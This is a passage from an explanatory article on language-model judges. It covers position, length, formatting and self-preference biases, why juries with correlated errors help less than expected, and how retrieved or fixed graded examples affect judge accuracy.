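Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, yet it was the most position-biased judge. A high test-retest score is therefore no evidence that a judge is fair, since a judge that always picked the first answer would score a perfect 1. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict about as often as Qwen when the answers were swapped, but showed almost no overall preference for either position. Some of its changes were due to chance, because its verdicts were also less consistent than Qwen's when the same prompt was repeated. The rest must have favoured the first position on some pairs and the second on others. A judge can therefore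 have a low position-bias figure even if its verdicts often depend on the order.

(Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance from 50% of the share of verdicts won by the first position. Without ties, swaps that change 18.9% of verdicts can move that share by at most 9.5 points, so the published 0.192 is probably the difference between the two positions' shares.)

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that stronger judges change fewer verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped. They tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax. On LLMBar, swapping changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, accuracy and the share of verdicts changed had a correlation of −0.957. This is partly arithmetic,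 because when one answer is clearly right and swapping changes the verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so an accurate judge can't change its verdict often.

The direction of position bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests on SummEval in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent results. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one, so a standard penalty on the first summary would have made its judgments worse.

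Tests that use identical answers may understate position bias, because a judge that is allowed to declare a tie can easily do so. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on such pairs, found a bias of at most 0.04, and reports that position bias has become negligible. The table above shows the results for one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the answers differed.

Pointwise grading has a position bias of its own. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges favour certain positions in the list of score descriptions, and which positions they favour varies by model. Rotating the list spreads the scores evenly over the positions, but it improved agreement with people only for judges that started with a strong bias.

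### Why two studies disagree about length

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues found almost none, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. Yang, Hou and Yang found a clear effect. Their verbosity measure was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 even for the MiniMax models. Both studies tested MiniMax M2.7, and its correlation in Norman and colleagues' study was 0.0004, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement.

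The two teams measured different things. Norman and colleagues used the natural lengths of MT-Bench answers, where length can vary with quality. If longer answers are usually better, a fair judge's scores will correlate positively with length, and if they are usually worse, a biased judge's scores may show no correlation. Yang, Hou and Yang added a fixed, harmless string of padding to LLMBar answers, which changes length without adding anything useful. This tests bias more directly, but they don't define exactly how they computed the score.

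Soumik's results point the same way. He expanded 50 answers to nearly three times their length, without changes that should have affected the verdict, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. All five of his judges also appear in the larger study:

| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
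|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

With 50 pairs, the last two values are within the range of chance, but the others are not. The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, even two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction, so combining the two orders may have cancelled part of the effect. On present evidence, verbosity bias is smaller in stronger judges but still present, and it varies a lot between them.

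Formatting had a larger effect than length. When Soumik showed the five judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), four strongly favoured markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality deserves. A strong model may often pick its own answers because they really are better, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers of equal quality. Two reference judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored answers by 20 models to 100 questions, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Self-preference is measured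 as how often a judge picks its own answer from such pairs, minus a baseline from pairs in which it wrote neither answer.

More capable models were not reliably less biased, and some of the best at telling good answers from bad strongly favored their own answers. The definition of equal quality is the weak point because it depends on two language models that have their own biases. Three experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on about 80% of a deliberately difficult sample.

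Self-preference seems to come partly from information about who wrote an answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models make selections, so writing style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judge wasn't told who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Removing names from the prompt is an easy precaution, but with ordinary text a judge may still favour a style that resembles its own.

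Self-preference can also be mistaken for position bias. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o mini favoured "response A" on 72% of tasks and calls this a first-position bias, but GPT-4o mini had written every response A. Yagubyan acknowledges that the study's design can't separate the two explanations.

### The same judge on another test

A judge's bias may be much larger on one set of items than on another. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answers changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, averaged over 17 judges. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which has judges compare chatbot replies that contain advertising, reports an average rate of 31% over eight judges, and the lowest was 24%.

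Judges' rankings also change between benchmarks. By the published kappas, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, though the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Some of these changes mean little, because all 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference moves a judge several places. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

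### Why a jury helps less than expected

A jury is a group of judges that decides by majority vote. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, at least three of them are right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942.

In practice, judges tend to fail on the same items. Yang, Hou and Yang describe this with a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability *q* that a judge gets it right. The values of *q* follow a beta distribution with parameters α = *ps* and β = (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, and *s* = 1/ρ − 1. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, *s* is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. This distribution piles up near 0 and 1, so most items are either easy for nearly every judge or hard for nearly every judge. The probability that exactly *k* of the five are right is

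C(5, *k*) · B(*k* + α, 5 − *k* + β) / B(α, β),

where C counts the possible choices of *k* judges and B is the beta function. The results are:

| Judges who are right | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 0 | 0.03% | 5.9% |
| Majority right | 94.2% | 82.1% |

Adding four judges raised accuracy by only two points. Correlated errors also make agreement between judges weaker evidence. If the judges' errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is almost certainly right, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is wrong about 9% of the time.

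The model predicts the accuracy of real juries well. For juries made of repeated samples from one judge, its median error on LLMBar was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for the independence assumption. Correlations in those juries ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, and five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Different models also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that carry as much information as *n* correlated ones:

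n_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The jury was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the jury. Weighting votes by accuracy and other methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. A third of the items were those on which human annotators disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on RewardBench.

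Using better judges doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) formed a jury from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which averaged 92% on a sample of RewardBench items. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, close to the 92.8% predicted by the beta-binomial model, whereas independent errors would have given about 98%. On pairs of replies that differed in safety, the correlation was 0.60 and the majority was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average member.

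### What the usual remedies leave

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This stops position from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of judge calls and leaves the affected pairs without a winner. It also doesn't correct biases from length, formatting or self-preference, which don't depend on order. The verdicts may also contradict one another. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) applied this rule with Llama 3.1 70B and found that 15% of small groups of answers had inconsistent rankings, such as A equal to B and B equal to C but A better than C. In 23% of pairs, the comparison disagreed with the scores the same judge had given the two answers separately.

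Some remedies target the other biases. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges compare answers on separate dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average, leaving about two thirds of it. Soumik combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and order swapping. This raised agreement with human votes by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

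Combining judges from different model families dilutes each model's preference for its own answers, but evidence is mixed on whether it makes their errors more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, and found that errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The jury was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet it did better than any of its members. Among the strongest models, Hossain and colleagues found that errors were no more independent across families, with a correlation of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies.

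Hossain and colleagues did find more independence between strong and weak judges. Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. But accuracy barely improved, because the added votes were also more often wrong. The mixed jury was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three-model jury. The researchers recommend measuring accuracy and shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before choosing how to count the votes.

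## How are annotated examples retrieved into a judge's prompt?

Unlike averaging and voting, annotated examples add information about how people grade, so they can correct an error that a judge makes every time. A judge that is too generous, for example, may become stricter once its prompt contains outputs that a person failed, along with the reasons. A company may have thousands of graded outputs but room for only a few in each prompt, so a program picks some for each new item, usually the ones most similar to it.

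### From sorting text to grading it

The method comes from text classification. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) used language models to sort users' requests, such as questions to a bank, into as many as 150 categories. The models of the time couldn't take prompts long enough to include at least one example of every category, which was the usual approach. Instead, an off-the-shelf embedding model found the labelled requests most similar to the new one, typically 20, and the prompt included only those. With ten labelled requests per category to search, Meta's Llama 2 70B reached 98.2% accuracy on the largest set of categories, compared with 95.1% for a classifier fine-tuned on the same examples.

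A judge can use the same method with grades instead of categories. Safety researchers have also adapted it in systems such as AgentAuditor, for the actions of AI agents, and Class-RAG, for harmful prompts.

### The procedure

1. People grade a set of outputs, and a program stores each one with its question, its grade and, if there is one, the grader's reason.
2. An embedding model turns each stored example into a vector *v*. It does this only once per example.
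3. When a new item arrives, the same model turns it into a vector *u*.
4. The program computes the similarity between *u* and every stored *v*, usually the cosine, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).
5. It ranks the examples by similarity and keeps the top *k*.
6. It puts these in order, often with the most similar one last.
7. It builds a prompt from the instruction, the rubric, the chosen examples with their grades and reasons, and the new item.
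8. The judge writes a verdict, and the program parses it.

Suppose a company wants its support chatbot to apologise before it explains a problem, and people have passed or failed four replies on that basis. A new reply, to a customer the company charged twice, explains the charge correctly but doesn't apologise, so it should fail. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the new reply's embedding be the vector *u* = (2, 1, 2), whose length is 3.

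| Stored reply | Grade | Vector | Cosine with *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: double charge, apologises and explains | Pass | (3, 1, 2) | 0.98 |
| B: double charge, apologises and promises a refund | Pass | (2, 0, 1) | 0.89 |
| C: late parcel, explains without an apology | Fail | (0, 2, 1) | 0.60 |
| D: late parcel, apologises and explains | Pass | (0, 3, 1) | 0.53 |

For reply A, *u* · *v* is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 11 and |*v*| is √14, or 3.742, so the cosine is 11 / (3 × 3.742) = 0.98. With *k* = 2, the program retrieves A and B, which are both about double charges and both passed. It leaves out C, the only reply that failed, although C has the same fault as the new reply.

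### Which text to compare

The ranking depends on which text the program embeds. If it embeds only the question, it finds answers to similar questions, whether or not those answers resemble the new one. If it embeds only the answer, it may find a similarly worded answer to a very different question. Embedding both is a compromise, though a long question can affect the ranking much more than a short answer does.

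Schoolwork is easier in this respect because many students answer the same question. The grader in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) searches only submissions to the same question and ranks them by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. If all the vectors have the same length, this gives the same ranking as cosine similarity. The system in *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) also limits its search to the same question, but searches the whole store when a question is new. It embeds each stored grading record as one string and compares it with the student's answer alone, so parts of the record that the answer can't contain, such as the grade, may affect the ranking.

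Restricting the search to the same question seems to help outside schools too. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), a paper on judging whether documents are relevant to a search query, cites an earlier comparison of seven selection strategies. The comparison recommended using many examples, all from the same query as the document being judged. It used only one open-weight model, and the advice is impractical for a large collection of queries because people would have to grade some documents for each one.

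### How many examples, and in what order

Five is a common default for *k*, the number of examples retrieved. It is the setting in LangChain's guide to its evaluation software, *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, and in MLflow's documentation for part of its open-source toolkit, *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*. A larger *k* covers more cases, but it makes each call more expensive and brings in examples less similar to the item being graded.

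Whether the judge benefits from more examples depends partly on the model. When Milios and colleagues filled a long prompt with examples instead of stopping at 20, Llama 2 70B's score on banking questions rose from 90.6% to 92.1%, while the 7B version's stayed at 89.5%. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a study of when a model can replace a human annotator, found that more examples sometimes helped, but the trends were mixed and differed between datasets.

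The order of the examples had a large effect on some of the older models. On the banking questions, Meta's OPT 13B was right 85.7% of the time when the most similar example came last, next to the new item, and 73.6% when it came first. For the larger Llama 65B, the figures were 90.7% and 88.1%. Larger models were less sensitive to order, so it may matter little for current judges, but putting the most similar example last takes no extra effort and is a sensible default.

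### Passes, failures and copying

Similar items often have the same grade, so the retrieved examples may all have the same grade too. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) warns that when one class is much more common than the others, all the examples may belong to it, and the model may then repeat that class and ignore the item. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), the most common label accounted for 53%, 76% and 70% of the retrieved examples on three text-annotation datasets.

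A one-sided set of examples isn't always a problem, because the grades of similar outputs are evidence about the new one. The same paper compared two language models with a vote among the retrieved examples, which uses no language model. When the examples all had the same label, the vote did at least as well as both models. The models were more accurate than the vote when the examples had four or more different labels, or when the two leading labels were almost tied. A language model judge therefore seems most useful when the retrieved grades conflict.

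The mix of labels in the examples can also bias a model. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), a model simulating survey answers chose the second option 82% of the time when every example had that answer and 58% of the time when none did. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a similar bias in a judge that grades answers to questions about videos and whose prompt includes a verdict for each example. The paper concludes that this bias is directional and not symmetric. If so, equal numbers of passes and failures won't necessarily cancel it out.

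The usual remedy is to retrieve a set number of examples for each grade. If that number were one, the program in the support example would choose A and C, and the judge's prompt would include a reply that failed for lack of an apology. But a quota hides how common failures are among similar outputs, and it may bring in a failure that has little in common with the item being graded. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* recommends that at least 30% of the graded examples be positive and at least 30% negative. That advice applies to the whole store, and a search of a balanced store can still return five passes for a particular item.

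A single very similar example can have a large effect on a judge's grade. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a language model tends to repeat the label of an example that closely resembles the new item, whatever that label is. When one of the examples was identical to the item, the model copied its label in most cases. One wrongly graded example in the store can therefore cause errors on every item that resembles it. Copying can also inflate a judge's test score if the test items, or near-duplicates of them, are still in the store.

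### Reasons and corrections

If an example has only a grade, the judge has to guess which feature of the output earned it. Adding a written reason solves this, but a person has to write it. The prompt should also keep the rubric. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, found that models graded too generously when they saw graded examples without the rubric. Using both gave the best results, although most of the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

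Many example stores are built from corrections to a judge's scores. In LangChain's software, a person who disagrees with a score changes it and writes an explanation, and the corrected example is available for later prompts within a minute or two. If the store holds more examples than the prompt allows, the software picks among them at random rather than by similarity. The idea goes back at least to ALLURE, a 2023 method. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language-model judges, describes ALLURE as repeatedly adding a judge's large errors to its examples.

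A store made only of corrections is a biased sample of outputs. If a judge's mistakes are mostly passing outputs that should fail, most of the corrections will be failures, and a judge given mostly failures as examples may become too strict. Storing some verdicts that the reviewer confirmed would reduce this risk. Reviewers who see the judge's verdict first may also defer to it, as some MT-Bench voters were willing to change their votes after seeing GPT-4's. MLflow lets people grade before or after the judge does, and grading first avoids this problem.

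### When similar means only the same topic

A deeper weakness of plain similarity is that embeddings largely capture what a text is about, while a grade may depend on a detail such as a missing apology or one wrong step in a proof. In the support example, the two replies most similar to the new one were about the same billing problem, but neither was a borderline pass or fail.

The results of Milios and colleagues suggest that how well similarity predicts a label depends on the task. As a baseline, they gave each text the label of its nearest neighbour. This was right for 85% of banking questions, where the category is more or less the topic. For emotions in online comments, the same method scored only 11 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the categories. They also replaced the retrieved examples with less similar ones that had the same labels. Accuracy fell for sorting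 requests but hardly changed for emotions. Grades for tone, honesty or harm probably have more in common with emotions than with banking topics, so similarity may be a weak guide to them.

An early remedy, from *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), is to choose only similar examples whose labels are among those the model has trouble telling apart for the item being labelled. On average, 44% of the examples chosen this way had the item's correct label, compared with 31% for plain retrieval.

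### Choosing examples around the boundary

Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) deal with the problem more directly in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*. Their method, GUIDE, looks for boundary pairs, which are two stored examples that have different grades but a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the support example, C and D are such a pair, with a cosine of (0 × 0 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 1) / (√5 × √10) = 0.99. The main difference between them is the apology. Plain retrieval ranked them last for the new reply, even though together they show the rule that decides its grade.

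GUIDE starts with random sets of 4 to 16 examples and measures how accurately the judge grades validation data with each set in its prompt. It then changes the best set so far, for instance by adding an example that is similar to one already there but graded one level higher or lower, or by swapping one for the other. Testing every possible set would take far too many calls, so a statistical model predicts which untried sets are promising, and the judge tests 32 sets per round. The search rewards accuracy, short prompts and boundary pairs, which are similar examples graded one level apart.

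After each round but the last, a language model writes new reasons for the training examples, using the best set as a guide. The instruction for a middle grade begins "Explain why this deserves a 1 (not a 0 or 2)", so the reason has to state what the reply lacks for a 2 as well as what it did well. The embeddings cover both the reason and the response, so two examples can be close partly because people graded them on similar grounds. Ordinary retrieval can't match on those grounds because a new item has no reason attached yet.

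After five rounds, GUIDE keeps the best set of examples and uses it for every item, so its prompt is fixed. It contributes a better criterion for choosing which examples to retrieve.

Chu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini on three datasets:

- Physics: 314 high-school answers to a question about electrical interactions, graded as meeting or not meeting each of 11 criteria.
- Chemistry: two tasks, each graded from 0 to 2 on two dimensions, with 163 to 184 answers.
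- Teacher education: four tasks on how teachers interpret mathematics teaching, graded from 0 to 2, with 229 to 236 answers each.

They compared GUIDE with plain retrieval and several other methods. The strongest rival was BRIDGE, which also searches for a good set of examples but doesn't look for boundary pairs. These are the average accuracies:

| Dataset | Fixed examples, no search | BRIDGE | GUIDE |
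|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Chemistry | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Teacher education | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

On the two datasets with three grades, nearly all remaining mistakes were off by one grade. These one-grade errors fell from 0.31 to 0.20 in chemistry and from 0.37 to 0.28 in teacher education, as one would expect if the examples clarified the boundaries between grades.

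Most of the improvement over the fixed examples came from searching for examples, since BRIDGE achieved much of it without boundary pairs. GUIDE's lead over BRIDGE is small given the size of the test sets. Only a fifth of the answers were used for testing, so its 4-point lead in chemistry is about six grades out of 140. For physics, the paper gives BRIDGE an accuracy of 0.90 and an error rate of 0.19, but these must add up to 1 when there are only two grades, so GUIDE's lead was either 2 points or 11. Because GUIDE changes both the choice of examples and the reasons, its lead over BRIDGE doesn't show which matters more.

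### Keeping rules beside the cases

Sometimes a person can state the deciding rule outright, so the judge doesn't have to infer it from examples. *MemAlign*, from the American software company Databricks, presents a method built around this idea. In one of its examples, which resembles the support case above, a judge approved a correct reply about a double charge, but an expert rejected it as too cold.

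In MemAlign, experts give written feedback along with their grades. A language model extracts general rules from the feedback, such as "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language", and the program stores them in what Databricks calls semantic memory. It stores individual cases, especially those the judge got wrong, in episodic memory. For each new item, the program puts every rule in the prompt but retrieves only the five most similar cases. If the experts change their minds, they can delete old feedback along with the rules derived from it.

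All the published results for MemAlign come from Databricks itself. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini with up to 50 graded examples per dataset and compared MemAlign with three prompt optimisers from DSPy. On ten datasets with detailed criteria, MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03, while the optimisers took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. On new items, MemAlign was more accurate than the optimisers at judging whether answers were correct and about as accurate on the other four kinds of task. One optimiser, GEPA, ran on its "light" setting, so a longer and more expensive search might have improved its results. MemAlign's retrieval step adds up to a second to each grading call.

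Databricks also reports that MemAlign often exceeded 90% accuracy on examples it had already seen, while the optimisers levelled off in the 70s and 80s. This is weak evidence of grading skill, because the search can return the same item with its correct grade, which the judge only has to copy. But it does mean the judge will probably apply a correction if the same case comes up again.

Removing either the rules or the cases lowered performance. Written feedback worked slightly better than grades alone with five or fewer examples, but the gap narrowed with more examples. These tests used only one dataset, which covers whether a model interprets technical jargon correctly.

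A case study from the same company has more detail. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, had nine judges grade different aspects of 50 data-analysis notebooks written by an AI system. The scale ran from 1 to 3, and each judge learned from about three quarters of the notebooks and graded the rest. Mean absolute error fell significantly for three judges and didn't change significantly for the other six. Nosov and colleagues then repeated the test with the rules alone:

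| What the judge graded | Original error | Change with rules and cases | Change with rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | −0.500 | −0.420 |
| Model use | 0.562 | −0.438 | −0.294 (not significant) |
| Handling of missing data | 0.474 | −0.421 | None |
| Logging of experiments | 0.062 | Not significant | +0.334 |

Nosov and colleagues had expected even the nearest notebooks to be too different to help, because they had so few and the problems were so varied. The rules alone made a nearly perfect judge of experiment logging much worse, so the cases seem to have been necessary to show where the rules applied. The one exception was data exploration, where the human graders disagreed most. The full method slightly increased error there, and dropping the cases may have helped.

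Some of these improvements rest on very few notebooks, because not every aspect applied to every notebook. For example, a drop in error from 0.474 to 0.053 would match a drop in total error from 9 points to 1 across 19 notebooks. The human grades also came with short justifications, which many stores of graded examples lack. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* recommends 50 to 100 graded examples, with a minimum of 10, and says the method isn't supported for judges that grade whole conversations.

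Removing the cases left the judge with no examples, so the comparison can't show whether the cases' similarity to the notebook being graded mattered. Five random cases, or the same five every time, might have helped the judge apply the rules just as well.

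## Do retrieved examples grade better than fixed ones?

Testing whether similarity matters requires four versions of one judge, all grading the same items. The first has no examples in its prompt, the second has the same few examples every time, the third has examples drawn at random from the store for each new item, and the fourth has the stored examples most similar to the item. All four should use the same rubric, the three with examples should use the same number of them, and the test items must not be in the store.

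The gap between no examples and fixed ones measures the value of seeing any graded examples. Random and retrieved examples both come from the same store and change with every item, so the gap between them measures the value of similarity. The gap between fixed and retrieved examples matters most to someone choosing a method, but it is harder to interpret, because a person usually picks a fixed set with some care, for instance so that it covers every grade, whereas retrieval selects examples only for their similarity to the item.

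A fixed set may also happen to contain poor examples, which lowers the judge's accuracy on every item. Chu and colleagues raised accuracy by 11 to 18 points by searching for a better fixed set and rewriting its reasons. Comparing retrieval with a carelessly chosen fixed set can therefore overstate the benefit of retrieval.

### Where similarity helped

The best evidence for retrieval comes from grading students' short answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* compared grading with no examples, five random examples and five retrieved examples, always taken from answers to the same question. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-preview, graded each answer from 0 to 100. The answers came from the public collections Texas (data structures), SAF (communication networks) and SciEntsBank (science).

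The table shows the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the judge's grade and the teacher's. Lower is better, and it weights large errors more heavily than mean absolute error does.

| Collection | Judge | No examples | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3 | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| Texas | GPT-4o | 20.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Texas | o1-preview | 21.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
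| SAF | GPT-4 Turbo | 27.5 | 24.1 | 22.9 |
| SAF | GPT-4o | 26.8 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| SAF | o1-preview | 20.6 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| SciEntsBank | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.6 | 30.9 | 28.5 |
| SciEntsBank | GPT-4o | 31.8 | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| SciEntsBank | o1-preview | 29.5 | 28.4 | 23.8 |

Retrieved examples did better than random ones in eight of the nine rows. For GPT-4o, random examples cut the error by 3.8 to 5.6 points, and retrieving similar examples instead cut it by a further 2.7 to 3.2 points. With the three collections combined, the advantage of retrieved examples over random ones was clear for the two GPT-4 models (p < 0.001) and borderline for o1-preview (p = 0.052). o1-preview was slow and expensive, and it graded only a sample of 200 answers.

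The conditions were unusually good for examples, though. The main prompt had no rubric and no model answer, so the examples were the judge's only information about how the teacher graded. Students also tend to give similar answers to the same short question. Texas has about 30 answers per question and SAF more than 200, so the five nearest answers may make almost the same point as the new one. A judge could then do well by repeating the grades those answers received. The study didn't test a plain average of the five retrieved grades, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from the judge's reading.

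In a smaller test in the same study, GPT-4o graded proofs by induction with five retrieved examples, with and without a rubric listing the seven steps a correct proof needs. The rubric made grades significantly more accurate on two of the four problems and had no detectable effect on the other two, so the retrieved examples had not made it redundant. The study didn't test whether similar examples still beat random ones when the prompt includes a rubric, which would be more useful to know because most judges already have one.

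### Where a fixed set did better

Retrieved examples did worse than fixed ones in *Improving In-context Learning Example Retrieval for Classroom Discussion Assessment* (Tran, Litman and colleagues, 2025), which used a judge to score 112 transcripts of English lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds. The judge, Meta's small Llama 3 8B, read five turns of dialogue at a time and decided whether the last turn contained a particular behaviour, such as a student building on a classmate's idea. The frequency of each behaviour determined a score from 1 to 4 for the whole lesson. Every prompt contained about ten examples.

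They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. On a four-point scale, mistaking a 1 for a 4 carries nine times the penalty of mistaking it for a 2.

| Examples in the prompt | Teacher links ideas | Teacher presses for detail | Students link ideas | Students give evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
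| Fixed | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Retrieved | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Half fixed, half retrieved | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Retrieved, with the fixed set's mix of labels | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| The same, after re-ranking | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Plain retrieval had the lowest agreement in every column. Tran and colleagues traced this to the mix of labels among the retrieved examples. For the two student behaviours, the fixed set always included three hard negatives, which are turns that resemble the behaviour but are too weak to count. The retrieved sets averaged only 1.2 and 1.9, and about a quarter of the prompts had none. For the teacher pressing for detail, the retrieved sets averaged 7.3 positives in ten examples instead of five.

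In the fourth row, the program went down the ranked list of similar turns and skipped any that would have made the mix of labels differ from the fixed set's. Agreement recovered to within 0.02 of the fixed set's on every behaviour but never exceeded it by more than 0.01, so similarity added almost nothing once the label mix was the same.

Re-ranking the examples did help. Tran and colleagues trained a small model, BERT, to predict which examples would make Llama more likely to give the right answer, and used it to reorder the 100 most similar turns. This raised agreement by 0.04 to 0.09 over balanced retrieval. The most similar examples are evidently not always the most useful, but predicting usefulness requires labelled data and another round of training. When the re-ranker was used without the balanced mix, agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.09.

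They then varied the mix of examples. For the teacher behaviours, agreement rose until half the examples were positive, then declined. For the student behaviours, agreement peaked at three hard negatives in ten examples and dropped quickly above four.

These differences are small, and they come from one small judge and 112 transcripts. The retriever had also been trained on unrelated tasks such as sentiment and reading comprehension. After further training on transcripts of maths lessons, it matched or slightly beat the fixed set (0.66, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.80). The study is therefore weak evidence that retrieval is worse than a good fixed set. It more strongly supports the conclusion that a search for similar items can leave out the examples that would most help a judge.

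### All four prompts in one test

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Es, 2025), a blog post from Ragas, a vendor of software for evaluating AI applications, tested all four kinds of prompt. Nine judges decided whether each of about 200 responses covered all the points in an expert's grading notes. A program generated the data, and people reviewed it and set the pass or fail verdicts. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of true cases that a judge finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right.

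| Judge | No examples | Fixed | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 95.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.0 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89.5 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 82.4 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
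| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| o3-mini | 87.4 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 91.4 |
| Average | 84.1 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 84.7 |

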